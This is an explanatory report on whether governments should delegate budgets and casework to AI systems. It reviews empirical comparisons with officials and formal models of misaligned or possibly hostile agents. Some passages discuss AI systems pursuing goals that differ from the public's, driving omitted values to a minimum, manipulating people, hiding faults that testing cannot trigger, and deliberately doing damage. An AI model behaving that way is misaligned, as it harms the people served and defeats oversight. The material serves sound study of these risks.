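Voters may not prefer disaster relief to prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked 2,932 American adults which kind of spending the government should put first, and 69 percent chose prevention while 20 percent chose relief. Prevention stayed ahead after people had read arguments for relief, and support for it held up among voters who distrust the government. People can easily sound sensible in a survey, but voters also passed ballot measures on disaster prevention as often as other measures.

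Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention because the news doesn't cover floods that never happen. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says officials are wrong to expect voters to punish spending on prevention. His conditions are that the project has support from both parties and isn't wasteful, and that officials explain why it is needed.

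Both studies can be right. People may want flood defences and still fail to reward the politician who builds them, because they never find out who did. In that case, whether an agent counts as faithful depends on whether it is judged by people's votes or their stated wishes. An AI system that followed the survey would move money from relief to prevention. It would not face election itself, but the politician in charge of it would, and could change its instructions.

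### Different officials, different answers

An applicant can also lose out because of which official happens to be assigned the file. If two officers in the same building decide asylum claims, and one grants 60 percent while the other grants 40 percent, the gap alone doesn't show that they judge claims differently. One might specialise in a country at war and see stronger claims.

If the office assigns files by lottery, this explanation fails, because over many cases each officer gets much the same mix of strong and weak claims. With 500 files each, luck would produce a gap of more than about 6 percentage points only one time in 20, so a gap of 20 points has to come from the officers.

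This means the other officer would have decided at least a fifth of the applicants' claims differently. If each claim has a correct answer, one officer would be wrong on each claim where the two would disagree, so between them they get at least 10 percent of their cases wrong. The lottery results don't show whether one is too generous or the other too strict.

Similar grant rates don't prove consistency either. Two officers could each accept half the applicants and choose entirely different halves. The lottery also cannot reveal an officer like Carla, who decided the same kind of case differently from week to week. An agency could detect this only by giving her the same file twice without telling her.

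Coglianese and Lai report that decisions on US disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Angelova and colleagues found that the bail judges they studied also differed in accuracy. For an applicant with a borderline claim, which official decides it can matter as much as anything in the file.

Coglianese and Lai also cite evidence that judges' criminal sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race. This is a different fault, because the errors lean in one direction and averaging across more judges would not cancel them out. A common scoring rule could make officials consistent with one another and still treat one group worse if whoever wrote the rule shared the bias.

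Better information doesn't always improve officials' decisions. Coglianese and Lai describe research showing that elected politicians tend to pick out the facts about public and private schools that support what they already believe. An officer like Ben would need only new figures to correct his mistake, but a politician with equally good aims might read the same figures and find a reason not to change anything.

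### Which officials make a fair baseline?

The studies that found misconduct by officials also found good conduct. Uganda's treasury released nearly all the school grants while the country was recovering from civil war, under strict checks before payment and outside audits by the World Bank. Zambia's fixed grants mostly arrived. Even in the Javanese villages that expected no audit, about 72 percent of the money went into the road. These figures reveal little about why officials behaved well. The treasury staff may have been devoted to schoolchildren or merely well supervised, and Hume would have advised planners to assume it was the supervision.

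Researchers are more likely to study an office where they expect to find something wrong, because one that works well gives them little to write about. In a later version of their work, Reinikka and Svensson describe Uganda in the mid-1990s as perhaps "somewhat of an extreme case", although they thought other African countries looked similar. On the other hand, some of the worst governments escape study because they keep poor records or refuse to release them. Averaging the published results therefore would not give a reliable estimate of the human error rate.

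The measures used to judge officials are also rough. Burgess and colleagues treat equal road spending per person as fair, but a thinly populated district may need more road per person than a city does. Olken's engineers could tell whether the gravel was in the road, but they did not ask whether the village would have been better off with a well. Accounts and core samples make it much easier to detect missing money than money that is spent as planned but does little good. The second problem may be more common in a well-audited country.

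Still, several of the studies measured the same kind of spending under weaker and stronger checks, and the differences are large.

| What the researchers measured | Weaker checks | Stronger checks |
|---|---|---|
| Road spending per person in districts of the Kenyan president's ethnic group, compared with the national average | Nearly 3 times, under autocracy | About 1.4 times, and possibly no more than average, under democracy |
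| Share of Uganda's school grants that reached schools | 13 percent, in 1991–95 | About 80 percent, in 2001 |
| Share of Zambia's school grants that reached schools | About a quarter, where district offices had discretion | Most of the money, where each school was due a fixed sum |
| Share of spending missing from Javanese village roads | About 28 percent, with an audit unlikely | Just under 20 percent, with an audit certain |

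A fair baseline has to cover this whole range, and a government needs to know where its own officials fall in it before it can say whether an AI system would do better. A developer who quotes Uganda's 13 percent to Seattle is comparing the system with Uganda's officials rather than Seattle's. A city with regular audits and a free press probably has less theft to stop, so the case for using a system there would have to rest on better or more consistent choices.

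The gains from using AI look much larger where checks on officials are weak, but there the same people who now misdirect the money would install and instruct the system. A president who can steer roads to his own districts can tell an AI system to do the same. Following Burgess and colleagues' list of towns, ranked by population and distance, would have spread Kenya's roads much more evenly in the 1980s without any AI, but President Moi had no reason to follow it.

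## How have AI systems done in direct tests against people?

Presidents who send roads to their own districts are easy to outperform, but most officials are harder to improve on. Over the past decade, researchers have compared algorithms with caseworkers, judges, tax inspectors and trained volunteers, and many of the recent tests use language models. People did better in several of these tests, while in others the result depends on what the researchers counted as a good decision.

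### Sharing coins and sending cash

Fairness is hard to score, so Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let the people affected vote on it in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In their experiment, groups of four played an online game. Each round, the players received coins, usually with one player getting more than the other three, and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a redistribution rule set how much each player got back. After trying two rules, the players voted on which to use for a final, paid round.

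Researchers, most of them at DeepMind, trained a learning system to design a rule that would win votes. Its rule paid players according to the share of their own coins they had contributed, and returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The rule won 66 percent of the votes against an equal split and 61 percent against paying people in proportion to the coins they put in. It won only 54.5 percent against a simpler rule that also rewarded the share contributed but punished free riders less harshly, and the two rules roughly tied where the coins were most unequal.

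Koster and colleagues then trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them for each vote they won. Among 244 new players, 62 percent preferred the system's rule to the human referees. The referees were too gentle with rich players who gave little and too stingy with poor players who gave most of what they had.

The human referees had an hour's training, which doesn't make them comparable to a finance minister, and the players didn't know which referee was human. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can also vote to take a minority's money. They deny that their results support government by AI, and would leave elected representatives to carry out policy.

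Togo's government used machine learning to distribute emergency payments. In 2020 it wanted to pay 60,000 people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts, but it had no register of who was poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues trained a system to estimate poverty from phone records. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022), they compared it with other rules that officials could have used, assuming there was enough money to pay 29 percent of the people in those cantons.

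| Rule for choosing recipients | Share of the poorest 29 percent missed |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53 percent |
| Poorest occupation first | 59 percent |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61 percent |
| Poorest cantons first | 67 percent |
| Lottery | 70 percent |
| The programme's original rule, favouring informal workers | 78 percent |

The original rule looks very poor in this comparison, but the government had written it for the area around the capital, where lockdowns had stopped informal workers from earning. The system also didn't beat every simple rule. In a simulated national programme, it missed 50 percent of the poorest people, while giving all the money to farm workers would have missed 48 percent. When the phone data or the model was 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 percent, which removed most of the system's advantage over choosing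 recipients by district.

Aiken and colleagues also did not know for certain who was poor. In the rural test, they relied on a survey-based score that captures about 48 percent of the variation in what people consume. The system had learned from the same kind of score, so its 53 percent measures disagreement with another estimate.

### Language models and caseworkers

The closest test to Seattle's problem comes from St. Louis, where caseworkers decide which homeless households get intensive housing help. Questionnaires about health and housing history produce a vulnerability score, but caseworkers can depart from it. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave two small language models the answers from 1,584 households, two at a time, and had the models choose which household in each pair should have priority. They then turned those choices into ranked lists.

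Repeated runs of a model over the same households produced inconsistent rankings of who needed help most. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, pairs of lists scored between 0.03 and 0.48. The lists also had little in common with the official scores. Unanswered questions affected how some households ranked, and a living arrangement that mattered a lot in one run could matter little in the next.

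Pokharel and colleagues also checked which lists best matched the caseworkers' actual choices. They paired households that got intensive help with households that didn't, and measured how often each list ranked the first one higher. Among single adults, the main vulnerability score did so 69 percent of the time and the better model 62 percent. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than chance.

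The researchers used small models because they had to keep confidential records on their own computers. When they gave larger models ten pairs of households from an earlier, public experiment, each model mostly gave the same answer when shown the same pair again. But across different pairs, the models sometimes favoured the household at greater risk and sometimes the one more likely to stay housed, much as ordinary people had in the original experiment. The unstable lists are therefore good evidence against using those two small models, but weaker evidence against language models in general.

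The St. Louis test also can't show whether the caseworkers chose well. Earlier research by three members of the same team found that caseworkers sometimes passed over the most vulnerable household for one that would gain more from intensive help. That looks like an error if the city wants to help the neediest first, and good judgment if it wants to end as much homelessness as possible. Some households probably missed out because nothing suitable was vacant that week.

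### Dividing a national budget

In April 2026, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times per country (*Social Policy of Large Language Models*, 2026). On average, the models gave pensions about 15 percent, roughly a third of the real share, and housing about 9 percent, more than four times the real share. Only Claude changed its division much between the two countries. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 percent between runs.

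Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models follow public debate, in which housing shortages get more attention than pensions. But the design of the test probably explains part of the gap. The prompt listed 72 budget lines, five on pensions and seven on housing. Spreading the money evenly would give pensions 7 percent and housing 10 percent, not far from what GPT-4o gave pensions (8 percent) and what the four models gave housing. The list also included schools, courts and the environment, while the real shares used for comparison leave almost no room for them, and anyone who had to fund schools from the same budget would give pensions a smaller share.

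The researchers compared the models with past budgets and never gave budget officers the same task. Officers would have started from last year's figures and the pensions the state already owes. To test whether a model could do their job, a government would have to give the model those obligations too.

### Language models and judges

Researchers can test judges more directly by giving them and a model the same invented case. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent regardless, as law students had done in the same experiment.

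In another experiment, judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules correctly every time, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner wasn't sure this counted in the models' favour, and asked whether people would want law students to be judges.

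In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared about 50,000 decisions by three AI models, lay people and legal professionals, and found the models more rigid. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored what would be just, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the law, while people weighed both. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's did.

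Whether rigidity is a fault depends on the case. A family clearly entitled to rent help is better off with a system that applies the rule consistently, since human officers often treat similar claims differently. A family whose income is $5 over the limit because of one overtime shift would rather see an officer who can bend the rule. An agency could tell a model to make such exceptions, but it would have to list them in advance or trust the model to decide which ones are reasonable.

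The consistency also does not extend across models. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 percent of cases. An agency that changed AI suppliers could therefore reverse its policy without anyone deciding to.

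Models have done worse when they had to write out their reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They got 72 percent of the facts right, but less than 40 percent of their legal reasoning was accurate. The examiners warned that a model's judgment could look legitimate until someone read it carefully. When another language model graded the answers, its grades differed substantially from the examiners', so an agency can't assume that one model will catch another's mistakes.

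Results elsewhere are mixed. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that language models resisted irrelevant influences such as prestige modestly better than people did, but that models varied too much to be recommended for courts yet. In Dane County, where bail judges did better than a risk score, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judges also did better than a language model deciding in their place.

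Developers have released much stronger models since these experiments. Newer models would probably do better on the Polish exam, because its questions have right answers. It is less clear that more capability would help a model decide how far to bend an income limit.

### Tests in working offices

Senegal's tax authority can audit only some firms each year, so it must choose how to allocate its audits. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had inspectors choose half of the year's audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. The algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to go ahead and detected 89 percent less evasion. They didn't reduce corruption either. In another version of the paper, the shortfall in detected evasion is 47 percent, so the size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain, but their audits detected more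 evasion in both versions.

Bachas and colleagues think the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the poor data could explain the result. They estimate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The tax authority's staff also carried out the audits the algorithm selected, and may have pursued them less eagerly than those their colleagues had chosen. If so, the experiment understates how good the algorithm's choices were, but an agency that adopted the algorithm would face the same reluctance.

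AI has done better as an assistant. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first got a legal assistant built on a language model and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant with only general training, and the third got only the general training. A district with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year than it would have with none. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the judges weren't resolving more cases by deciding them worse. Appeals are a rough measure of quality, though, because people who can't afford a lawyer may accept a bad judgment.

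The judges used the assistant mainly to clarify legal concepts and improve their drafts, so the gain shows what an agency can get while leaving authority with officials. It doesn't show whether such tools change the decisions themselves. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on AI risk assessment in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

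### Outcomes nobody sees

Bail judges have to predict what defendants will do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to make the same prediction. They estimated that following it could cut crime by released defendants by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to about 42 percent without increasing crime. The judges seemed to err in large part because they treated irrelevant details as predictive.

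Kleinberg and colleagues could see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Almost every such comparison has this problem, and they had to work around it. Suppose the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed for shouting threats in the courtroom. If his file omits the threats, he looks as safe as other defendants with similar files, and the algorithm gets credit for a release that might have ended badly.

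Their solution relied on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases reaching judges more or less at random. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release they know, and have the algorithm pick 10 of them to jail. They then compare how the remaining 80 behaved with how the strict judge's 80 did. This is a fair test of how well the algorithm chooses which additional defendants to jail, but it can't test releasing people whom even lenient judges would jail.

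Housing offices have the same gap in their records, because a city can follow the families it helps but may lose track of those it refuses. Suppose an AI system would have helped 100 families whom officers turned away. If the city scores decisions only for families that officers approved, it leaves out those 100 cases, where the system might have corrected the officers.

### Copying officials and measuring the wrong thing

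Because data on outcomes are often missing, many researchers count how often a system agrees with officials. A perfect score would mean the system had copied every fault in the officials' decisions. A system trained on Kenya's road budgets from the 1980s would score best by sending road money to the president's districts, as officials did.

Averaging many officials' decisions doesn't fully solve the problem of finding a correct standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared three models with 123 retired judges on two invented criminal cases, and used the judges' average sentence as the standard. All the models came closer to the average than the judges did. The paper concludes that the models would also be closer to any plausible correct sentence, but that doesn't follow, because the correct sentence could differ from the average and be closer to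 what some of the judges chose.

Five judges might sentence the same defendant to 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they miss it by 2.4 years on average. A model that recommends 9 years misses it by 1, so it scores better than the judges. But if the judges as a group are too harsh and the right sentence is 5 years, they miss by 3.4 years on average and the model misses by 4.

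Measuring real outcomes can also go wrong if an agency picks the wrong outcome. In the best-known case, US health systems chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost was a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal, which was care for the sickest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care, so the algorithm rated them as less needy.

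The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, so testing it against people at forecasting next year's costs would not have revealed the racial disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health records. They estimated that removing it would raise the proportion of Black patients among those the algorithm selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A housing office could make a similar mistake if it judged its results by counting court evictions, because a frightened family that moved out before the landlord filed a case would count as a success.

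### Keeping some cases for officials

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, studied how US agencies use AI in disability claims and in choosing targets for securities enforcement. They concluded that ordinary legal review, before or after the fact, is poorly suited to such tools. Instead, they would require each agency to test its system for as long as it is in use, by reserving a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand. They call this prospective benchmarking.

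A city that gets 10,000 applications for rent help a year could draw 500 by lottery and send them to officers, who don't see what the AI system would decide, while the system decides the rest. As with asylum files assigned by lottery, a large gap between the two approval rates would have to come from differences in how the officers and the system decide.

The city can also compare how many families in each group lose their homes, counting those who got help and those who didn't. If it gives both groups the same amount of money per applicant, it doesn't need to know what would have happened to any particular family. This deals with the missing outcomes as long as the city can trace every family. It doesn't work for contracts, because the city sees whether the winning builder finishes on time but not whether the losing builders would have.

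Reserving cases also keeps the comparison up to date, because this year's officers decide this year's applications. But the officers may behave unusually, either because they know they are being tested or because they are out of practice. And if the system is better, the families whose cases are reserved will face more mistakes. If officers get 10 percent of cases wrong and the system gets 8 percent wrong, officers deciding 500 reserved cases a year would make about 10 more mistakes than the system would have.

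### How many cases are enough?

A difference between 10 percent and 8 percent is worth having, but a short trial would probably miss it. Suppose the city accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this one. The number of cases it needs in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

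1.96 and 0.84 are the standard multipliers for those two choices. The middle part reflects how much each error rate varies by chance. The last part is the difference squared, so the number of cases needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller.

| Officers' error rate | System's error rate | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5 percent | About 430 |
| 10 percent | 8 percent | About 3,200 |
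| 10 percent | 9 percent | About 13,500 |

The city needs fewer files if officers and the system decide the same ones and a panel marks both sets of decisions. About 1,600 files are enough if both are wrong on 5 percent of files, only the officers are wrong on another 5 percent, and only the system is wrong on another 3 percent. But the city can carry out only one decision for each family, so it can't use real outcomes to compare the two sets of decisions in this design.

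With 500 reserved cases a year, the city would need nearly four years to confirm the 2-point difference, even if it also checked the thousands of cases the system decided. By then the city would probably have replaced the model, and Vanderbilt's contract experiment shows that one model's results can be a poor predictor of another's.

Ruling out rare disasters takes far more cases. If a system fails seriously with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 300 clean cases, the city can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, the city would need 300,000 clean cases, or 30 years of applications. Inventing 300,000 variations on the same few hundred files would be faster, but those cases would not be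 independent.

No agency holds its officers to this standard. A caseworker who decides 500 cases a year for 30 years without a serious failure has shown only that her failure rate is probably below 1 in 5,000.

Even 300,000 cases without a failure show only how a system behaves under the conditions tested. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, had five models choose working hours for imaginary workers from a menu that gave each option a score. When told to serve the worker faithfully, the models picked the best option in every run. Each model did about 225 of these runs, which would put its failure rate below about 1.3 percent if the runs were independent. When a conflicting objective was added, Claude still mostly picked the best option, but other models moved workers to higher or lower incomes. Some of that was obedience to the new instructions, but nobody could have predicted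 from the earlier runs which models would change their choices.

Officials can also behave well until something tempts them. An agency can test for this by sending a fake applicant to offer a cash bribe, because bribery is a known temptation. To test an AI system for a similar fault, testers first have to guess what might trigger it.

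## How close must an AI system's preferences be before delegating to it pays?

Suppose a city has tested an AI system and knows that its preferences differ somewhat from the public's. The city can still gain by using the system if the benefit of its better information or steadier work outweighs the loss from that difference. A small invented budget shows how to express that loss in money.

### The cost of the wrong weights

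The city has $100 million to divide among new homes, rent help and repairs. The public gives these programmes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its welfare is

welfare = 0.5 ln(homes) + 0.3 ln(rent help) + 0.2 ln(repairs)

Each bracket contains the amount of money a programme gets, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling that amount adds the same welfare whether it goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $20 million to $40 million, so each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before.

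If programme i has weight wᵢ and receives xᵢ dollars, one more dollar for it adds about wᵢ/xᵢ to welfare. If this gain were higher for repairs than for homes, moving a dollar from homes to repairs would raise welfare, so the best division makes the gain equal for all three programmes. Each programme's share of the budget then equals its weight, giving $50 million to homes, $30 million to rent help and $20 million to repairs.

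An agent with weights vᵢ follows the same logic and gives programme i the share vᵢ. With a total budget of B, the public would get Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢB) from its own division, and it gets Σ wᵢ ln(vᵢB) from the agent's. B drops out of the difference, leaving

loss = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero when the agent's weights match the public's and positive otherwise.

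Waste gives the loss a more familiar unit. If a perfectly aligned office loses a share s of the whole budget and divides the rest correctly, every programme gets (1 − s) times as much, and welfare falls by −ln(1 − s). That equals the agent's loss when

s = 1 − e^(−loss)

| Agent | Homes | Rent help | Repairs | Loss | Same as wasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the public's weights | $50m | $30m | $20m | 0 | Nothing |
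| Slightly off | $45m | $32m | $23m | 0.005 | 0.5 percent |
| Overfunds repairs | $31m | $30m | $39m | 0.105 | 10 percent |
| Nearly forgets repairs | $60m | $39m | $1m | 0.429 | 35 percent |

The slightly-off agent misallocates $5 million, but this harms the public only about as much as losing $500,000 would. For small errors, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so an agent can make a noticeable error and still do little harm.

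The agents in the last two rows each move $19 million away from where the public wants it, but the one that cuts nearly all repair funding does over three times as much harm as the one that overfunds repairs. It takes 95 percent of the money for repairs, including the first few million that do the most good, while the other takes 38 percent of the money for homes.

These figures allow a rough comparison with officials. About 24 percent of the spending on Javanese village roads went missing. If the officials spent the rest exactly as villagers wanted, an honest agent that misjudged its budget as badly as the one that overfunds repairs would have done better than they did, but one that gave almost nothing to one of three programmes would have done worse.

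The logarithm exaggerates the harm of neglect, since it treats a programme with no money as an infinite loss. If square roots replace the logarithms, with weights that leave the public's best division unchanged, overfunding repairs wastes about 5 percent of the budget, nearly forgetting them wastes about 13 percent, and dropping them altogether wastes 20 percent. Neglect is still the worse mistake, but the loss is much smaller than under the logarithm. A city would have to decide which function fits each programme better, since losing the last dollar for emergency shelter in January is probably worse than losing the last dollar for repainting.

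### Floors, and what they miss

Neglect is also easier to prevent than overfunding. Suppose the city requires every programme to get at least 10 percent of the budget. The agent that gives almost nothing to repairs must now give them $10 million, and it divides the other $90 million in its usual proportions. The waste falls from 35 percent to about 4 percent. The rule doesn't change what the agent that overfunds repairs does, because that agent already gives every programme more than the minimum.

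A floor protects only the things someone thought to list. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that if an agent's goal includes only some of the things people value, and the agent ever settles on a final outcome, everything the goal omits ends up at the lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as some of an omitted thing remains, the agent can trade it for a little more of what it was told to pursue. For example, if the goal is the number of homes repaired, the quality of each repair falls to the minimum that will pass inspection.

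This may be tolerable if the inspections are strict. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can end up worse off without limit when the things left out of the agent's goal can keep falling and no surplus of one good can make up for an endless loss of another. A more capable agent gets further towards that outcome, so the same omission does more harm. One remedy they propose is letting people revise the goal at regular intervals, which in their model leaves people better off even under pessimistic assumptions. Seattle's council does something similar with the city's officials by adopting a new spending plan every two years.

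### Whose weights does the system have?

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models to divide Spain's and Germany's social budgets, and the formula can be applied to the results. Their paper gives comparable real shares for pensions, health, family, employment and housing. Rescaling both sets of shares so that these five areas add up to 100 percent removes schools and courts, which had made the original comparison unfair. After rescaling, the models give pensions about 26 percent on average, while the real share is about 49 percent. If the real shares were exactly what the public wanted, the models' division would be as bad as wasting about 20 percent of the money.

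That assumption is doubtful, since the real shares also reflect promises that governments made decades ago. A 25-year-old in Madrid who can't find a flat might prefer the models' budget. The formula suggests that the smallest items need the closest scrutiny, and the models consistently gave no more than 1 percent each to the care of unaccompanied minors, work against human trafficking and the integration of ethnic minorities. But an even split across the 72 items would give each only 1.4 percent, so such small shares are neglect only if the public wants much more.

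A city that dislikes a system's weights can try to change them with better instructions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that the developer's training gives the system a baseline and that customers can move it only a limited distance from there. Park measures that distance with the same divergence as the budget example, so the distance from an agent's baseline shares to the public's shares is exactly the loss in the table. By this measure, the agent that gives almost nothing to repairs would have to move about four times as far to match the public's shares as the agent that overfunds repairs.

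Park tested the idea on commercial models and on versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The training made Llama much less likely to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. It also changed whose interests the model favoured, rather than making it neutral. So a city that buys a system also gets priorities set by a company that the city's voters didn't choose. The city can avoid some of this by training its own model, or by enforcing floors outside the model so that they don't depend on it following instructions.

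### What better information is worth

Misaligned agents are worth considering only because they may know or do something that the principal can't. Park cites a 2002 result by the economist Wouter Dessein that delegation is efficient only if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's for the principal to rely safely on the agent's information. In the budget example, the required closeness has a definite value.

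Suppose the weights change from year to year. In half of all years they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before. In the others, storms damage many houses, and the weights for homes and repairs swap. Officials share the public's aims but can't tell in advance which kind of year it will be, so their best option is to budget by the average weights, spending 35, 30 and 35 percent. The resulting loss is equivalent to wasting 6.4 percent of the budget every year.

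An AI system that predicts the storms correctly beats these officials if its own weights waste less than 6.4 percent. A system that is $5 million off is well within that limit. If its weights waste 10 percent, it does worse than the officials even though it predicts the storms better. The limit would be lower if the officials had better forecasts, because the system's predictions would then add less.

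The same arithmetic applies when voters disagree. If half of them want a split of 50, 30 and 20 percent and the other half want 20, 30 and 50, every voter would see the compromise of 35, 30 and 35 as a waste of 6.4 percent. An AI system that was half a percent away from the compromise would be closer to it than any voter is. It makes little sense to require an AI system to match the public's preferences perfectly when voters disagree this much.

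### Any problem, or one known kind of problem

The city in the budget example knew what it was delegating, but Herrmann and colleagues ask what it would take to delegate any decision without knowing which ones will come up. Even if the agent shared the principal's values, the principal would need to have what they call total trust in it, a condition from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and colleagues. Total trust means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a benefit of at least a certain size, she comes to expect at least that much herself.

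The condition is even stricter if the agent's values may differ from the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that once the principal knows the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must share every strict preference she has between two options. If they disagree about a single pair, that pair might come up, and she would regret delegating the choice.

David, the officer who slightly favours the south, fails this test because he can choose wrongly when the two services are almost equally good. A city that might face any pair of services has to allow for such a case. But if one service in every pair is far better than the other, David could choose for his whole career without making a mistake.

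Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which delegating is safe despite disagreement. A principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent. Somebody will offer to sell her a bet that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't know the price yet. The agent always puts the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks the agent is far too timid, because she believes rain is certain when it says 60 and impossible when it says 40.

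At a price of 55 cents, she would refuse the bet on her own, while the agent buys it exactly when rain is coming. At 90 cents, they both refuse. Delegating doesn't make her worse off at any price, even though she would overrule the agent on the 90-cent bet if she heard its forecast of 60 percent. So she would do better to hear the forecast and decide for herself. Delegating is the better choice here only if she has no time to hear the forecast, as is often the case for an office with thousands of applications.

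### A box worth opening

Another of their examples shows the tradeoff between an agent's information and its misalignment. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and the principal gets whatever is inside if she opens it. Since the average is 2, she always opens it when she decides alone.

The agent first learns one number that is not in the box. If that number is −5, the box must hold 3 or 8, so the agent should open it. If the number is 3, the two remaining numbers average 1.5, so the agent should still open the box. If the number is 8, the remaining two average −1, so the agent should leave the box shut. An aligned agent that follows this rule earns the principal 2.33 on average.

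The misaligned agent has the same information, but a coin toss determines whether it values opening the box 4 more or 3 less than the principal does.

| Who decides | Average payoff to the principal |
|---|---|
| The principal alone | 2.00 |
| Informed agent, aligned | 2.33 |
| Informed agent that overvalues opening by 4 | 2.00 |
| Informed agent that undervalues opening by 3 | 1.83 |
| Informed agent, equally likely to be either of these | 1.92 |

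The principal should keep this decision for herself, as Herrmann and colleagues conclude. They used a scoring system to compare the options. Their printed total leaves out two of the agent's gains, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion.

An agent that overvalues opening a box by less than 1, or undervalues it by less than 1.5, makes the same choices as an aligned agent and earns the principal the full 2.33. If it overvalues opening by more than 1, it opens every box, as she would have done without it, so its information doesn't help her. If it undervalues opening by more than 1.5, it does harm by leaving shut some boxes that were worth opening. Within one decision problem, a small difference in values can therefore have no effect, while a slightly larger one can eliminate the whole benefit of delegating.

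### Reach

So far the principal and the agent have had the same options, but Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent with more. In their example, the principal can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one shut and earns 0.67 per box. An agent with the same values and no better information can reach those three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5, so it earns 1.90 per box. The principal would gain by delegating even if the agent kept as much as 1.20 per box for itself.

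A housing officer with a list of vacancies can offer a family one of them. An AI system connected to every landlord's records might find a chain of moves that houses five families at once, and a city might accept some odd priorities in the system to get that result.

The example makes reach look favorable because both of the extra boxes are safe. A housing system with the power to sign leases can house families faster, but it can also commit the city to ten years of rent on a building nobody wants. Herrmann and colleagues warn that reach can make outcomes much worse if it adds bad options, and they mention that AI systems may have means of manipulating people that humans lack.

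A city largely controls a system's reach by choosing which accounts and records to connect. It could start with a few connections, compare the system's results with its officers', and add more connections if the system does well. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from experience in this way, but they think it becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, because learning from a mistake could then mean suffering a terrible outcome.

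### When the system might be hostile

All these calculations require some idea of what the agent wants. The June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, drops that requirement. The AI system in their model either shares the designer's aims completely or tries to do as much damage as it can, and the designer can't tell which. Their example is medical, but it also applies to rent help.

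Suppose 900 families apply, and the city knows that 400 of them will be evicted without help. Helping one of those 400 scores +1, and helping one of the other 500 scores −1 because the money would have done more elsewhere. If officers can't tell which families will be evicted, helping everyone scores −100, so helping no one is better, with a score of 0.

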